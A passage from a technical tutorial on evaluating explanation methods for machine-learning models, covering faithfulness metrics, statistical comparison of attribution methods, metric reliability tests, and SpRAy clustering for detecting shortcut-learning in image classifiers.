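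Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solve this by changing what a model believes. They make one copy of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer "no". "No, she is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good metric, applied to the first copy, should give that explanation the higher score. The table shows how often each metric did so for two models, on simple facts and on questions that need several steps of reasoning:

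| Metric | Facts, Qwen 2.5 7B | Facts, Gemma 2 9B | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning cut short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Reasoning replaced with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Mistakes added | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Reasoning reworded | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP on the reasoning | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.540 |
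| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Inserted word | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Zaman and Srivastava found that no metric beat 0.5, the score for guessing, on every task and model. Rewording was the most dependable, with five of eight results significantly above 0.5 when their two other tasks are included. No metric scored significantly above 0.5 on the multi-step questions.

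The last two rows understate how good those metrics are, because the metrics give only a few possible scores and a tie counts as a failure. A metric that assigned each explanation 0 or 1 at random would tie half the time and score 0.25. The zeros probably mean that the inserted word appeared in neither explanation, so both got the same score. When the researchers had the dots test record only whether the answer changed, instead of how far the answer's probability moved, the test's score on facts fell from 0.824 to 0.008 for Qwen. This is a good reason to use probabilities where the model provides them.

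The known answers are also less certain than in a network whose weights someone set by hand. In the main experiments, the researchers changed a model's beliefs by putting the new fact in its prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. They checked the edits by testing whether each model gave its supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other explanation. The edits worked well for simple facts but failed more than half the time on another task, about capital cities, so the scores on that task are weak evidence about the metrics.

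Simple facts are therefore the fairest test. On these, the dots metric scored the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time for Qwen and 28% of the time for Gemma. An evaluator who validated the metric on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would usually have picked the wrong explanation.

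## Combining scores across predictions and testing the metric itself

Suppose an evaluator scores two explanation methods on the same five predictions, with higher scores being better:

| Method | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

Method A has the higher mean, but B scores higher on four of the five predictions, so someone reading a single explanation should usually expect a better one from B. The mean would be the right summary if a score of 0.9 were four and a half times as good as a score of 0.2, but few metrics have a scale on which that comparison makes sense. It is safer to report both the mean and the share of predictions on which each method scores higher, and to plot all the scores. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores varied widely between images, although earlier papers had reported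 only means.

One extreme result can also distort the averages in a much larger study. Selbæk and Hammer left out a dataset because partial dependence curves reproduced the outputs of one of their four types of model so badly that this result dominated every average that included it. They acknowledge that leaving the dataset out also removed the clearest real example of a failure their theory predicts. They could have kept it by reporting medians or separate results for each model.

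### Choosing which predictions to score

The evaluator should draw the predictions at random, before seeing any explanations, and use the same ones for every method. The number needed depends on how much the difference between two methods' scores varies across predictions. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, its mean has a standard error of 0.03 over 100 predictions and 0.006 over 2,500. A mean difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance with 100 predictions, but probably not with 2,500.

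Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, took the same number of images from every class, with at least 100 in total. They used one photograph from each of 200 bird species and 15 images from each of seven colonoscopy classes. They then calculated how many of these images they would have needed for the method that won most often to stay the same in 95% of samples. On average, they would have needed 70% of the images for four methods that alter the image, such as occlusion, and 26% for four methods that pass gradients back through the network. The calculation assumes that the observed shares of wins are the true ones, so it can't show that the full set of images was large enough.

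Using equal numbers of examples per class keeps a common class from dominating the combined score. Suppose a test set has 950 X-rays of healthy patients and 50 that show a tumour. Method A scores 0.02 higher on the healthy patients, and method B scores 0.30 higher on those with tumours. Over the whole set, A scores 0.004 higher, although a hospital may care most about the 50 images on which B is much better. Tomsett and colleagues found differences between classes on CIFAR-10. Heatmaps of frogs generally scored better than those of other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and worse when the least relevant were removed first, for reasons the researchers had not yet worked out.

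Many evaluations leave out inputs that the model misclassified. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, scored 256 images per dataset, all correctly classified. This simplifies the comparison because the predicted class and the true class are the same. But people often want an explanation because the model made a mistake, and a method that works well on easy photographs of horses may do badly on those the model misclassifies as cows. An evaluator who includes errors has to decide whether to explain the predicted class or the true class. They should also report scores for the errors separately, because the errors of a 95% accurate model would hardly affect the overall mean.

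### Paired tests and independent evidence

Some images get high scores with every method and others get low ones. A paired test removes this variation by using only the difference in score between two methods on the same image. Gevaert and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the sum of the ranks for the positive differences with the sum for the negative ones.

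In the example with five predictions, A's one win is the largest difference and gets rank 5. Its four losses get ranks 1 to 4, which total 10. The rank totals therefore favour B, but five predictions are too few for a statistically significant result. Even if one method won all five, the two-sided p-value would be 0.0625, above the usual limit of 0.05.

With thousands of images, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Gevaert and colleagues therefore also report the share of images on which one method scores better than the other. They compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's attributions over several reference images and so takes much longer to compute. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of the images by most metrics. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored better on most images by almost every metric, so the extra computation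 would have been wasted.

What counts as an independent observation depends on the conclusion. If a hospital is choosing a method for one model, it can treat each X-ray as an observation. A claim that SHAP generally beats partial dependence needs evidence from different datasets, and ten thousand images from one dataset count as a single observation. Selbæk and Hammer averaged results from 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and random split into one value for each of their 13 datasets before testing. Splits of the same dataset share most of their rows, so treating each as independent would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

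They also corrected for the number of comparisons. Four methods form six pairs, and testing all six makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. With the Holm correction, the smallest of the six p-values has to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. SHAP's lead of 0.096 over partial dependence was significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.019. The difference of 0.011 between partial dependence and accumulated local effects was not, with a corrected p-value of 0.78.

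Pooling results from different datasets can hide a pattern as well as exaggerate one. When Selbæk and Hammer ranked the results from all datasets and models together, their score correlated with infidelity at only 0.12. When they compared the four methods within the same dataset, model and split, the average correlation was 0.43. The second figure matters more to someone choosing a method, because they have one dataset and one model.

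### How flexible settings let a favoured method win

None of these statistics helps if the evaluator tries several versions of a metric and reports the most flattering one. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, measured how much an evaluator can manipulate results this way. They compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), saliency (here the size of the gradient, without its sign) and KernelSHAP by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. On handwritten digits, replacing the deleted pixels with random noise gave saliency the best score, 20.23 against 25.19 for LRP. Replacing them with a blurred copy gave LRP the best score, 19.31 against 22.96.

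They then searched for settings that favoured a chosen method over the other two. They allowed three numbers of pixels per step, three replacements (two kinds of noise and blurring), and attributions with or without normalisation. That makes 18 combinations, all based on common choices in the literature. These are the results on PneumoniaMNIST, a dataset of small chest X-rays:

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
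|---|---|---|---|
| Common default | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each of the three methods can score best under some settings. In the last row, KernelSHAP leads by only 0.40 on 500 images, which may not be a reliable difference, but a paper that reported only that row would still list KernelSHAP first. On ImageNet and a dataset of clothing pictures, however, saliency scored best whichever method the search for settings was meant to favour.

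This can happen without cheating. A researcher who gets a disappointing result may suspect that the replacement value is unsuitable, try another, and stop when the new method looks good. Metrics with more settings leave more room for this. Wickstrøm and colleagues note that localisation metrics usually have one setting or none, while faithfulness metrics have at least three.

One remedy is to rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks. Researchers can then no longer make a method win by picking one combination, but they can still influence the result by choosing which combinations to include. The average can also mix results from tests that address different questions. For example, a bank may want to know how an applicant differs from a typical approved customer. Replacing features with random noise tests something else, so including that result makes the average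 less relevant to the bank.

An average rank can also be hard to interpret. On ImageNet, Saliency had the best score in every setting the paper lists but the worst average rank of the three. It must have ranked low in most of the settings the paper doesn't list. Readers can check this only if the evaluator reports the results for each setting.

Fixing the settings in advance is simpler. Selbæk and Hammer used the settings from the papers that introduced each metric, stated them and did not tune them. For faithfulness correlation, for example, they drew 50 random groups, each containing 30% of the features, and replaced those features with their training means. A researcher who adopts defaults before seeing any results can't have chosen them to help a particular method, though they may not be good settings.

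### Whether the ranking is the same from image to image

Even with fixed settings, the metric itself may be unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a test of reliability from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners give the same people similar marks. Here each image acts as an examiner that ranks the explanation methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the rankings agree:

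$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. α is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random.

For example, suppose method A beats method B on eight of ten images. Of the 45 pairs of images, the better method differs in 16, so $D_o$ is 16/45, or 0.36. Two ranks drawn at random from all 20 (ten firsts and ten seconds) differ with probability 100/190, so $D_e$ is 0.53. Alpha is then 1 − 0.36/0.53, or about 0.32, although A won on 80% of the images.

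Tomsett and colleagues computed alpha on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for four attribution methods, with and without the edge detector that ignores the model. Of the three metrics in the table, the first two remove 100 pixels in order, and the third correlates each pixel's attribution with the drop in the output when only that pixel is removed.

| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without it | Random colours, without it |
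|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The best value in the study was 0.48, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Even the 0.48 was partly due to the edge detector, which consistently ranked low when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Without it, the rankings of the four real methods were less consistent across images.

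These values cast more doubt on comparisons of single explanations than on comparisons of averages. With two methods and many images, α equals $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which the better method ranks first. An α of 0.65 corresponds to ranking first on about 90% of the images, 0.48 to about 85% and 0.04 to 60%. Tomsett and colleagues compared more than two methods, so the conversion is only a guide, but it shows that a metric with an α below 0.65 can still identify the method with the better average very reliably. With 10,000 images, the confidence intervals around their means were so narrow that they were barely visible in the plots. However, when α is low, the method with the best average can't be assumed to have given the best explanation of a particular image.

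A low alpha may not be due to a flaw in the metric. Gradient times input is right about the toy network at *x* = 0.5 and wrong at *x* = 2, so a perfect metric would rank it differently at the two inputs. A useless metric can also get a high alpha by being consistent, for example if it always gave the edge detector the best score.

A separate check is whether the metrics agree with each other. The two removal orders did not, and ranked the methods in nearly opposite ways. Across images, the single-pixel correlation was at best weakly related to the score for removing the most relevant pixels first, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.34 depending on the attribution method. All three metrics supposedly measure faithfulness, so an evaluator who reports one of them has to say which claim it tests. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one task, and they present their results as proof only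 that such metrics can be unreliable.

Alpha also depends on the network. Gomez and Mouchère suspected that metrics rank methods differently from image to image partly because networks behave erratically on damaged pictures. They trained networks on both normal and damaged images, with a loss function that discourages overconfidence. Averaged over eight metrics and five datasets, this raised alpha by about 0.07 for a set of 12 methods, but the effect varied a lot. On photographs of cars, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one metric and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another. Like the masked training of Hase and colleagues, this approach doesn't help explain a network already in use.

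Their significance tests also use a misleading sample size. For each way of training, they drew 5,000 bootstrap samples, which are new sets of images drawn with replacement from the original 100 to 200. They then tested whether the two lists of 5,000 alphas differed. Every difference in their main comparison was significant, but this is weak evidence because the test treats each bootstrap sample as new data. Drawing 50,000 samples from the same images would have made even smaller differences significant.

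### Small disturbances and large ones

MetaQuantus, the framework by Hedström and colleagues, tests a metric by disturbing the input or the network before computing the explanations and their scores. Small disturbances leave the predicted class unchanged. For images, they might add noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel or multiply each network parameter by a random number very close to 1. Large disturbances are strong enough to change the predicted class. A good metric's scores should change very little under small disturbances and a lot under large ones.

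Four numbers between 0 and 1 measure this:

- how similar the scores stay after a small disturbance, given by the average p-value of a Wilcoxon test;
- how often each explanation method keeps its rank after a small disturbance;
- how different the scores become after a large disturbance, given by one minus the average p-value;
- how often an explanation gets a worse score after a large disturbance.

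The overall score is their mean. The table shows six of the ten metrics that Hedström and colleagues tested on ImageNet with three explanation methods. The two middle columns are averages over disturbances of the input and of the network.

| Metric | Rank kept after a small disturbance | Score worse after a large disturbance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.698 |
| Parameter randomisation | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.697 |
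| Max-sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.610 |
| Complexity (entropy) | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.562 |
| Pointing game | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.480 |

If a metric returned random numbers, each of the three methods would keep its rank one time in three, scores would get worse half the time, and the p-values would average about 0.5. The overall score would be about 0.46. Faithfulness correlation's results are close to all of these values, so in this experiment it was barely distinguishable from noise.

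The likely reason is that an ImageNet photograph has about 50,000 pixels, and faithfulness correlation samples only a limited number of random groups of them. In a study of an almost identical metric, Gevaert and colleagues divided each image into about 100 segments and removed random groups of segments instead of pixels. When they repeated the measurement 100 times on the same images, the segment version gave much steadier scores on large photographs.

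The pointing game has a different problem when the box around an object fills most of the photograph. The highest point of almost any heatmap then falls inside the box, so the score hardly changes when the explanation becomes nonsense. Hedström and colleagues found that localisation metrics responded better to such changes on a dataset with smaller boxes.

The overall score also has flaws. When a disturbance has no systematic effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so the expected overall score for a metric with some random variation is at most about 0.875. P-values also measure how detectable a change is, not how large. The entropy score, for example, lost points because its values shifted slightly but consistently, even though the ranking of the methods never changed.

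A more basic objection to the large disturbances is that the framework requires scores to get worse when someone scrambles the network, yet the explanation method may explain the scrambled network accurately. A faithfulness metric should then give it a good score. The requirement makes even less sense for simplicity, since a broken network needn't have complicated explanations. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid, because it may consistently measure the wrong thing. The resilience test is therefore the more useful half of the framework. It can show that a metric's rankings are mostly noise, which is reason enough to change the metric's settings or stop using it.

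### Explanations damaged by known amounts

Validity is easier to test when we know which of two explanations is better. Selbæk and Hammer produced such pairs by damaging explanations. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, as they did for their fit-free predictor, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times that of the curve. They also shuffled the values along each curve. If a curve shows that high blood pressure raises a risk score and low blood pressure lowers it, the shuffled version may show the opposite.

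They then checked how often each metric scored the intact explanation better than the damaged one. Guessing would be right half the time. The figures are averages over 13 datasets, and the last column also includes the noise level of 1.

| Metric | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Scrambled | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Fit-free predictor | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
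| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Gini sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity (entropy) | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

Faithfulness correlation was right 98% of the time. Selbæk and Hammer's own score was right almost as often, and the difference was not significant in a paired test over the datasets (p = 0.37).

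Infidelity detected strong noise but scored the scrambled explanation better than the intact one about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because infidelity mostly tests the sizes of attributions, which scrambling preserves. Their use of small random changes to the input may also have contributed, because such changes favour attributions close to the gradient, while the curves describe whole contributions. An intact curve therefore might not score well. Removing whole features might have given a different result.

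Gini sparseness and the entropy score did worse than guessing at every level of damage. Noise tends to inflate the attribution of some features at random, which makes the explanation look more concentrated and therefore simpler. The metrics are not at fault, since neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but it is a mistake to include them in a table of scores and treat a higher total as a sign of a better explanation.

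The test's limits apply mainly to the metrics that passed. Selbæk and Hammer point out that they damaged curves, and that some metrics work on attributions derived from those curves, which may have given those metrics an advantage. The kind of damage also matters. Noise makes a curve jagged, so neighbouring inputs get very different explanations, which is what max-sensitivity measures. If they had instead replaced each curve with a smooth but wrong one, max-sensitivity would probably have missed the damage, since it gives a perfect score to an explanation that never changes.

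Distinguishing an explanation from a damaged copy is also easier than choosing between SHAP and LIME, which make different kinds of error. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a metric that gives a scrambled explanation a better score than the original can't be relied on to measure faithfulness with those settings.

Faithfulness correlation came first here and last of ten in the MetaQuantus experiment. The results are compatible because the tables had 5 to 57 columns, while the photographs had tens of thousands of pixels. Fifty random groups can cover 20 columns well but not 50,000 pixels. The tests also measured different abilities, and a metric may easily detect heavy damage but still be too noisy to rank three similar methods. So a metric that has passed a test on one kind of data needs another test before it is used on a different kind.

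### Agreement between metrics and between datasets

Larger comparisons have looked for a metric or method that does well across datasets. Gevaert and colleagues applied 14 attribution methods to eight image datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs, and scored the results with more than a dozen metrics, including removal tests in both orders, infidelity and max-sensitivity. Correlations between most pairs of metrics were fairly low. Krippendorff's alpha, which measured how consistently each metric ranked the methods from image to image, was also mostly low, and the most consistent metrics on one dataset were not always the most consistent on another.

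The rankings of the methods changed too. On the small black-and-white images, most methods beat random attributions on nearly every metric. On large photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some metrics, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and a relative of Integrated Gradients did well on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this is because the first two methods mark broad regions and the other three mark individual pixels. They conclude that developers should test methods on their own data instead of relying on published rankings.

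LATEC, the benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, covers 17 methods and 20 metrics. Its faithfulness metrics tended to agree when they worked in similar ways, so a majority vote among metrics is a poor way to choose a method. With five removal metrics and one randomisation test, for example, the removal metrics will determine the result because there are more of them.

Gevaert and colleagues found that versions of the same metric with different replacement values gave similar results, which seems to contradict the work on manipulated settings. On ImageNet, deletion scores with a constant colour and with blurring had a correlation of 0.87. They therefore recommend choosing one replacement value and not spending time on the others.

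But they calculated these correlations across images, separately for each explanation method. A high value means that the same images get high scores with both replacements, not that the same method wins. Suppose lower scores are better, and two methods get these scores on three images:

| Method | Constant colour | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |

Each method's scores with the two replacements have a correlation of 1, yet A scores better on every image with a constant colour and B scores better on every image with blurring. For the same reason, their advice to compute only one removal order is risky. The strong correlation they found between scores for the two orders across images doesn't rule out the reversed rankings that Tomsett and colleagues found.

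In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about attributions that explain why a model is uncertain. They evaluated these attributions with eight metrics on data about wine quality and handwritten digits. Most of the metrics ranked the attribution methods consistently from one input to the next, unlike those of Tomsett and colleagues, but Schiller and colleagues still concluded that no single metric was enough.

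### Choosing and reporting metrics

Gevaert and colleagues recommend a small pilot study before the main evaluation. In their ImageNet example, they ran every metric on 64 images and dropped those with an alpha below 0.3. From the rest, they picked metrics that had low correlations with one another, and then compared the methods with random attributions and with each other. Their procedure saves computation, but it selects for consistency, and a metric can be consistently wrong. Adding a test with damaged explanations and a check of the settings gives the following procedure:

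1. **State the claim.** Write down what the explanation is supposed to tell its reader, and choose metrics that test that claim. Report stability and simplicity separately from faithfulness.
2. **Fix the plan.** Before seeing any results, choose the predictions, the replacement value, the number of features to remove and the summary. List any other settings that would be equally defensible.
3. **Check the software.** Explain a simple model whose answer is known. Selbæk and Hammer found that the standard LIME library stores two copies of its coefficients for regression models, one with the signs reversed, and that the obvious choice turned every explanation upside down. They now test LIME on a model that rises with one feature and check that its coefficient is positive.
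4. **Test the metrics.** On a separate set of predictions, check that each metric gives real explanations better scores than random, scrambled and heavily blurred ones. Repeat the measurement with new random numbers, and drop or adjust any metric whose ranking keeps changing.
5. **Score every method on the same predictions.** Include random attributions and, for images, an edge detector. Keep wrongly classified inputs and show them separately, along with the results for each class.
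6. **Report more than a mean.** Give the share of predictions on which each method wins, a confidence interval for the difference, and a paired test corrected for the number of comparisons. For a general claim about methods, use several datasets and count each one once.
7. **Try the other settings.** Repeat the comparison with the alternatives from step 2, and print the results for each. If the winner changes, say so.

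Quantus and a similar toolkit, OpenXAI, save evaluators from programming the metrics themselves. Schiller and colleagues describe Quantus as one of the most comprehensive, with over 30 metrics. They also cite a survey in which Quantus had the widest coverage of any toolkit, though it covered only 6 of the 12 properties that Nauta and colleagues list. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest using both toolkits to build a public database of results, which would let others see how a method performs under settings its inventors did not choose. Researchers who report only that they used "faithfulness correlation from Quantus" leave out the group size and the replacement value, either of which can change which method wins.

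## Grouping explanations so that people can review a whole dataset

Even a well-tested metric only gives each explanation a score. If a fifth of a model's heatmaps mark a watermark, they may all score well, and nobody will learn about the watermark until someone looks at the heatmaps. Few people will look at thousands of them, but a computer can group similar ones, and a person can then look at a few from each group.

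*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a procedure for grouping explanations so that people can review a whole dataset. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. Researchers use the name for models that get the right answers by relying on shortcuts.

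### The steps of Spectral Relevance Analysis

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink all heatmaps to the same size. They added up the attributions within each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, and grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to the $k$ heatmaps most like it. They set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of heatmaps.
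4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph, sort them from smallest to largest, and read the number of groups from the largest gap.
5. Sort the heatmaps into that many groups and show the groups to a person, usually on a two-dimensional map that places similar heatmaps close together.

The eigenvalues work as a count of groups for the following reason. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they don't. The matrix is $L = D - W$, where $W$ contains these weights and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each heatmap's number of links. For any list $v$ with one number per heatmap,

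$$v^{\top} L v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This is zero only if every pair of linked heatmaps has the same number. If the graph consists of four separate pieces, each piece can have its own number, so there are four independent solutions and four eigenvalues of zero.

Real groups usually have a few links between them, which raises these eigenvalues slightly. For four heatmaps with one link between A and B and another between C and D, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of 0.01 between B and C changes them to about 0, 0.01, 2 and 2.01, and the largest gap still comes after the second. Similarly, eigenvalues of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.41 suggest four groups, because the largest gap, 0.38, comes after the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which let them compare classes with different numbers of images.

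### Horses and a source tag

The researchers tried the procedure on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, which cover 20 object classes. One of their models was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear model. It recognised horses about as well as a neural network did, with an average precision of 80.5% against 81.6%, so the test scores gave no reason to suspect a problem.

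SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for "horse":

- heatmaps that mark a horse and its rider;
- heatmaps that mark a source tag in portrait-format photographs;
- heatmaps that mark a source tag in landscape-format photographs;
- heatmaps that mark wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

The tag is a small copyright notice from an online collection of horse pictures, and it appears in about a fifth of the horse images. It probably produced two groups because shrinking portrait and landscape heatmaps to the same square puts the tag in different grid cells.

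When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs and, separately, the neural network's heatmaps, the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first one, which indicates a single group. The four groups therefore reflect how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs, not just what the photographs look like.

The researchers then cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed to "horse".

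This is strong evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, but it doesn't show that SpRAy can discover an unknown shortcut, because the researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting individual heatmaps.

Editing a feature out of photographs is a better test of whether a model uses it than comparing accuracy on photographs with and without it. Both models recognised horses more often in photographs with hurdles. Judging by the heatmaps, the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, while the neural network used the horses, which photographers often capture from the front in mid-jump. Painting out the hurdles could distinguish these two explanations, whereas the accuracy figures can't.

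### Aeroplanes and padded borders

The aeroplane class is better evidence that SpRAy can find patterns people have missed. The researchers had inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes and noticed nothing odd about aeroplanes. SpRAy then showed large gaps between the eigenvalues for that class, and the heatmaps in one small group marked the top and bottom edges of the image.

The network needed square inputs, so the researchers extended each photograph to a square by repeating its outermost pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this added plain blue strips above and below the picture, which the network learned to treat as evidence for "aeroplane".

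To check this, they replaced the strips with mirrored image content, a random colour, sky blue or random noise, or cropped the photograph to avoid them. On aeroplane photographs, noise lowered the score the most and sky blue the least. Adding plain borders to photographs without aeroplanes also raised their aeroplane score. This is stronger evidence than the noise result alone, because noise makes a photograph unlike the training data, but general damage of that kind would be unlikely to raise the score. The effect was larger for landscape photographs, which are padded at the top and bottom, than for portrait ones, which are padded at the sides, and this matches the heatmaps.

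The network relied only partly on the padding. Its aeroplane heatmaps mostly marked the aeroplane, which may be why people had overlooked the padded borders.

### What an edit confirms

Clustering is mainly a way to examine the model, and it assumes the heatmaps are accurate. If an explanation method consistently marks the wrong pixels, SpRAy will put the resulting heatmaps in a distinct group. Guided Backprop, for example, marked planted tags even when the model ignored them, so its heatmaps could form a "tag" group for a model that doesn't use the tags.

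An evaluator can check a group's heatmaps by editing the inputs. If the heatmaps mark a tag and removing the tag lowers the score, the model used the tag and the heatmaps were right about it. If the score stays the same, the heatmaps may be wrong, or the model may have switched to other evidence, as the film-review classifier does when "superb" is removed but "brilliant" remains. Either result applies only to the group tested.

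The evaluator also needs to rule out that the change came from general damage to the image caused by the edit. In the horse case, the neural network served as a control, because such damage would probably have affected its output too. A simpler check is to cut a patch of the same size from another part of the image.

Grouping images can also provide evidence about a model without any explanations. *Cluster Paths* (2025) groups images by the activity of a network's internal units. In one experiment, most cat pictures in the training data had a red patch and most dog pictures had a blue one. The method sorted the images into two or three groups at each of four layers, and each image's path was its sequence of groups. When the patch colours were random, the paths still split almost entirely by colour. This is good evidence that the network's internal representation depended on the patch, but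 the experiment doesn't test any explanation method.

### Ranking the classes of a large dataset

With 20 classes, a person can compare the eigenvalues of each one. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the classes by their second eigenvalue, and "horse" came first for the Fisher vector classifier. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated the ranking. They clustered each class several times, with different numbers of groups, and averaged a separability score $R$ over the set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings:

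$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

$R$ compares how far apart the groups are with how spread out each one is. Suppose a clustering in one dimension puts points at 0 and 1 in one group and points at 9 and 10 in another. The squared distances between the group averages and the overall average add up to 40.5, and the squared distances between the points and their own group's average add up to 1, so the ratio is 40.5. For groups of (0, 4) and (6, 10), the ratio is 18/16, or about 1.1. Reviewers start with the classes that have the highest τ.

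Anders and colleagues tested the score on handwritten digits. They made ten datasets, one for each digit, in which a fifth of that digit's images had a distinctive colour, and trained a network on each dataset. To see whether a network had learned to rely on the colour, they coloured all its validation images. Six of the ten digits had a high τ. For five of those, accuracy fell from at least 98% to below 30%, so the warning was justified. The sixth, the digit 1, was closer to a false alarm, since its network still classified more than half of the coloured images correctly. The digit 8 had a τ close to zero, although its network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8.

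On ImageNet, they examined the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and judged whether each class contained a likely shortcut. The score ranked classes with a likely shortcut well above the others within the top 20, but did little better than chance within the other two sets. The researchers conclude that a high τ is an excellent indicator of a shortcut and that a low τ does not rule one out. The evidence about low τ is convincing because they found shortcuts even among the lowest-ranked classes, but the evidence about high τ is weaker because it comes from 20 classes and the researchers' own judgment.

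The groups revealed several features that a user would want to know about. Heatmaps for "garbage truck" highlighted a watermark, and some for "stole" highlighted the heads of shop mannequins. "Laptop" had the highest τ because many of its training images show the same laptop lid from the same angle.

### Shortcuts without a fixed place

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell. If one heatmap puts all its attribution in the bottom left cell and another puts it all in the bottom right, SpRAy treats them as completely different, even if both mark the same tag. Colours, textures and brightness have no fixed place, so in the digit experiment Anders and colleagues kept separate attributions for red, green and blue. Researchers often add these together for display, but doing so here would have hidden the role of colour.

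They also clustered attributions for units inside the network. Deeper layers often respond to the same pattern wherever it appears, so position matters less there. The best layer varied by class, with "laptop" separating most clearly at the input and "swimming trunks" at the fourth of the layers they tried.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, group predictions by concepts instead. They treat each internal unit as a concept, such as feathers or the colour red, and record how much it contributed to the prediction. This gives a vector ν for each prediction. For each class, they describe the training vectors as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds:

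$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the share of cloud $i$, $\mu_i$ is its centre and $\Sigma_i$ describes its shape. Each centre is a prototype, a typical way for the network to arrive at that class. A reviewer sees the training image closest to each prototype.

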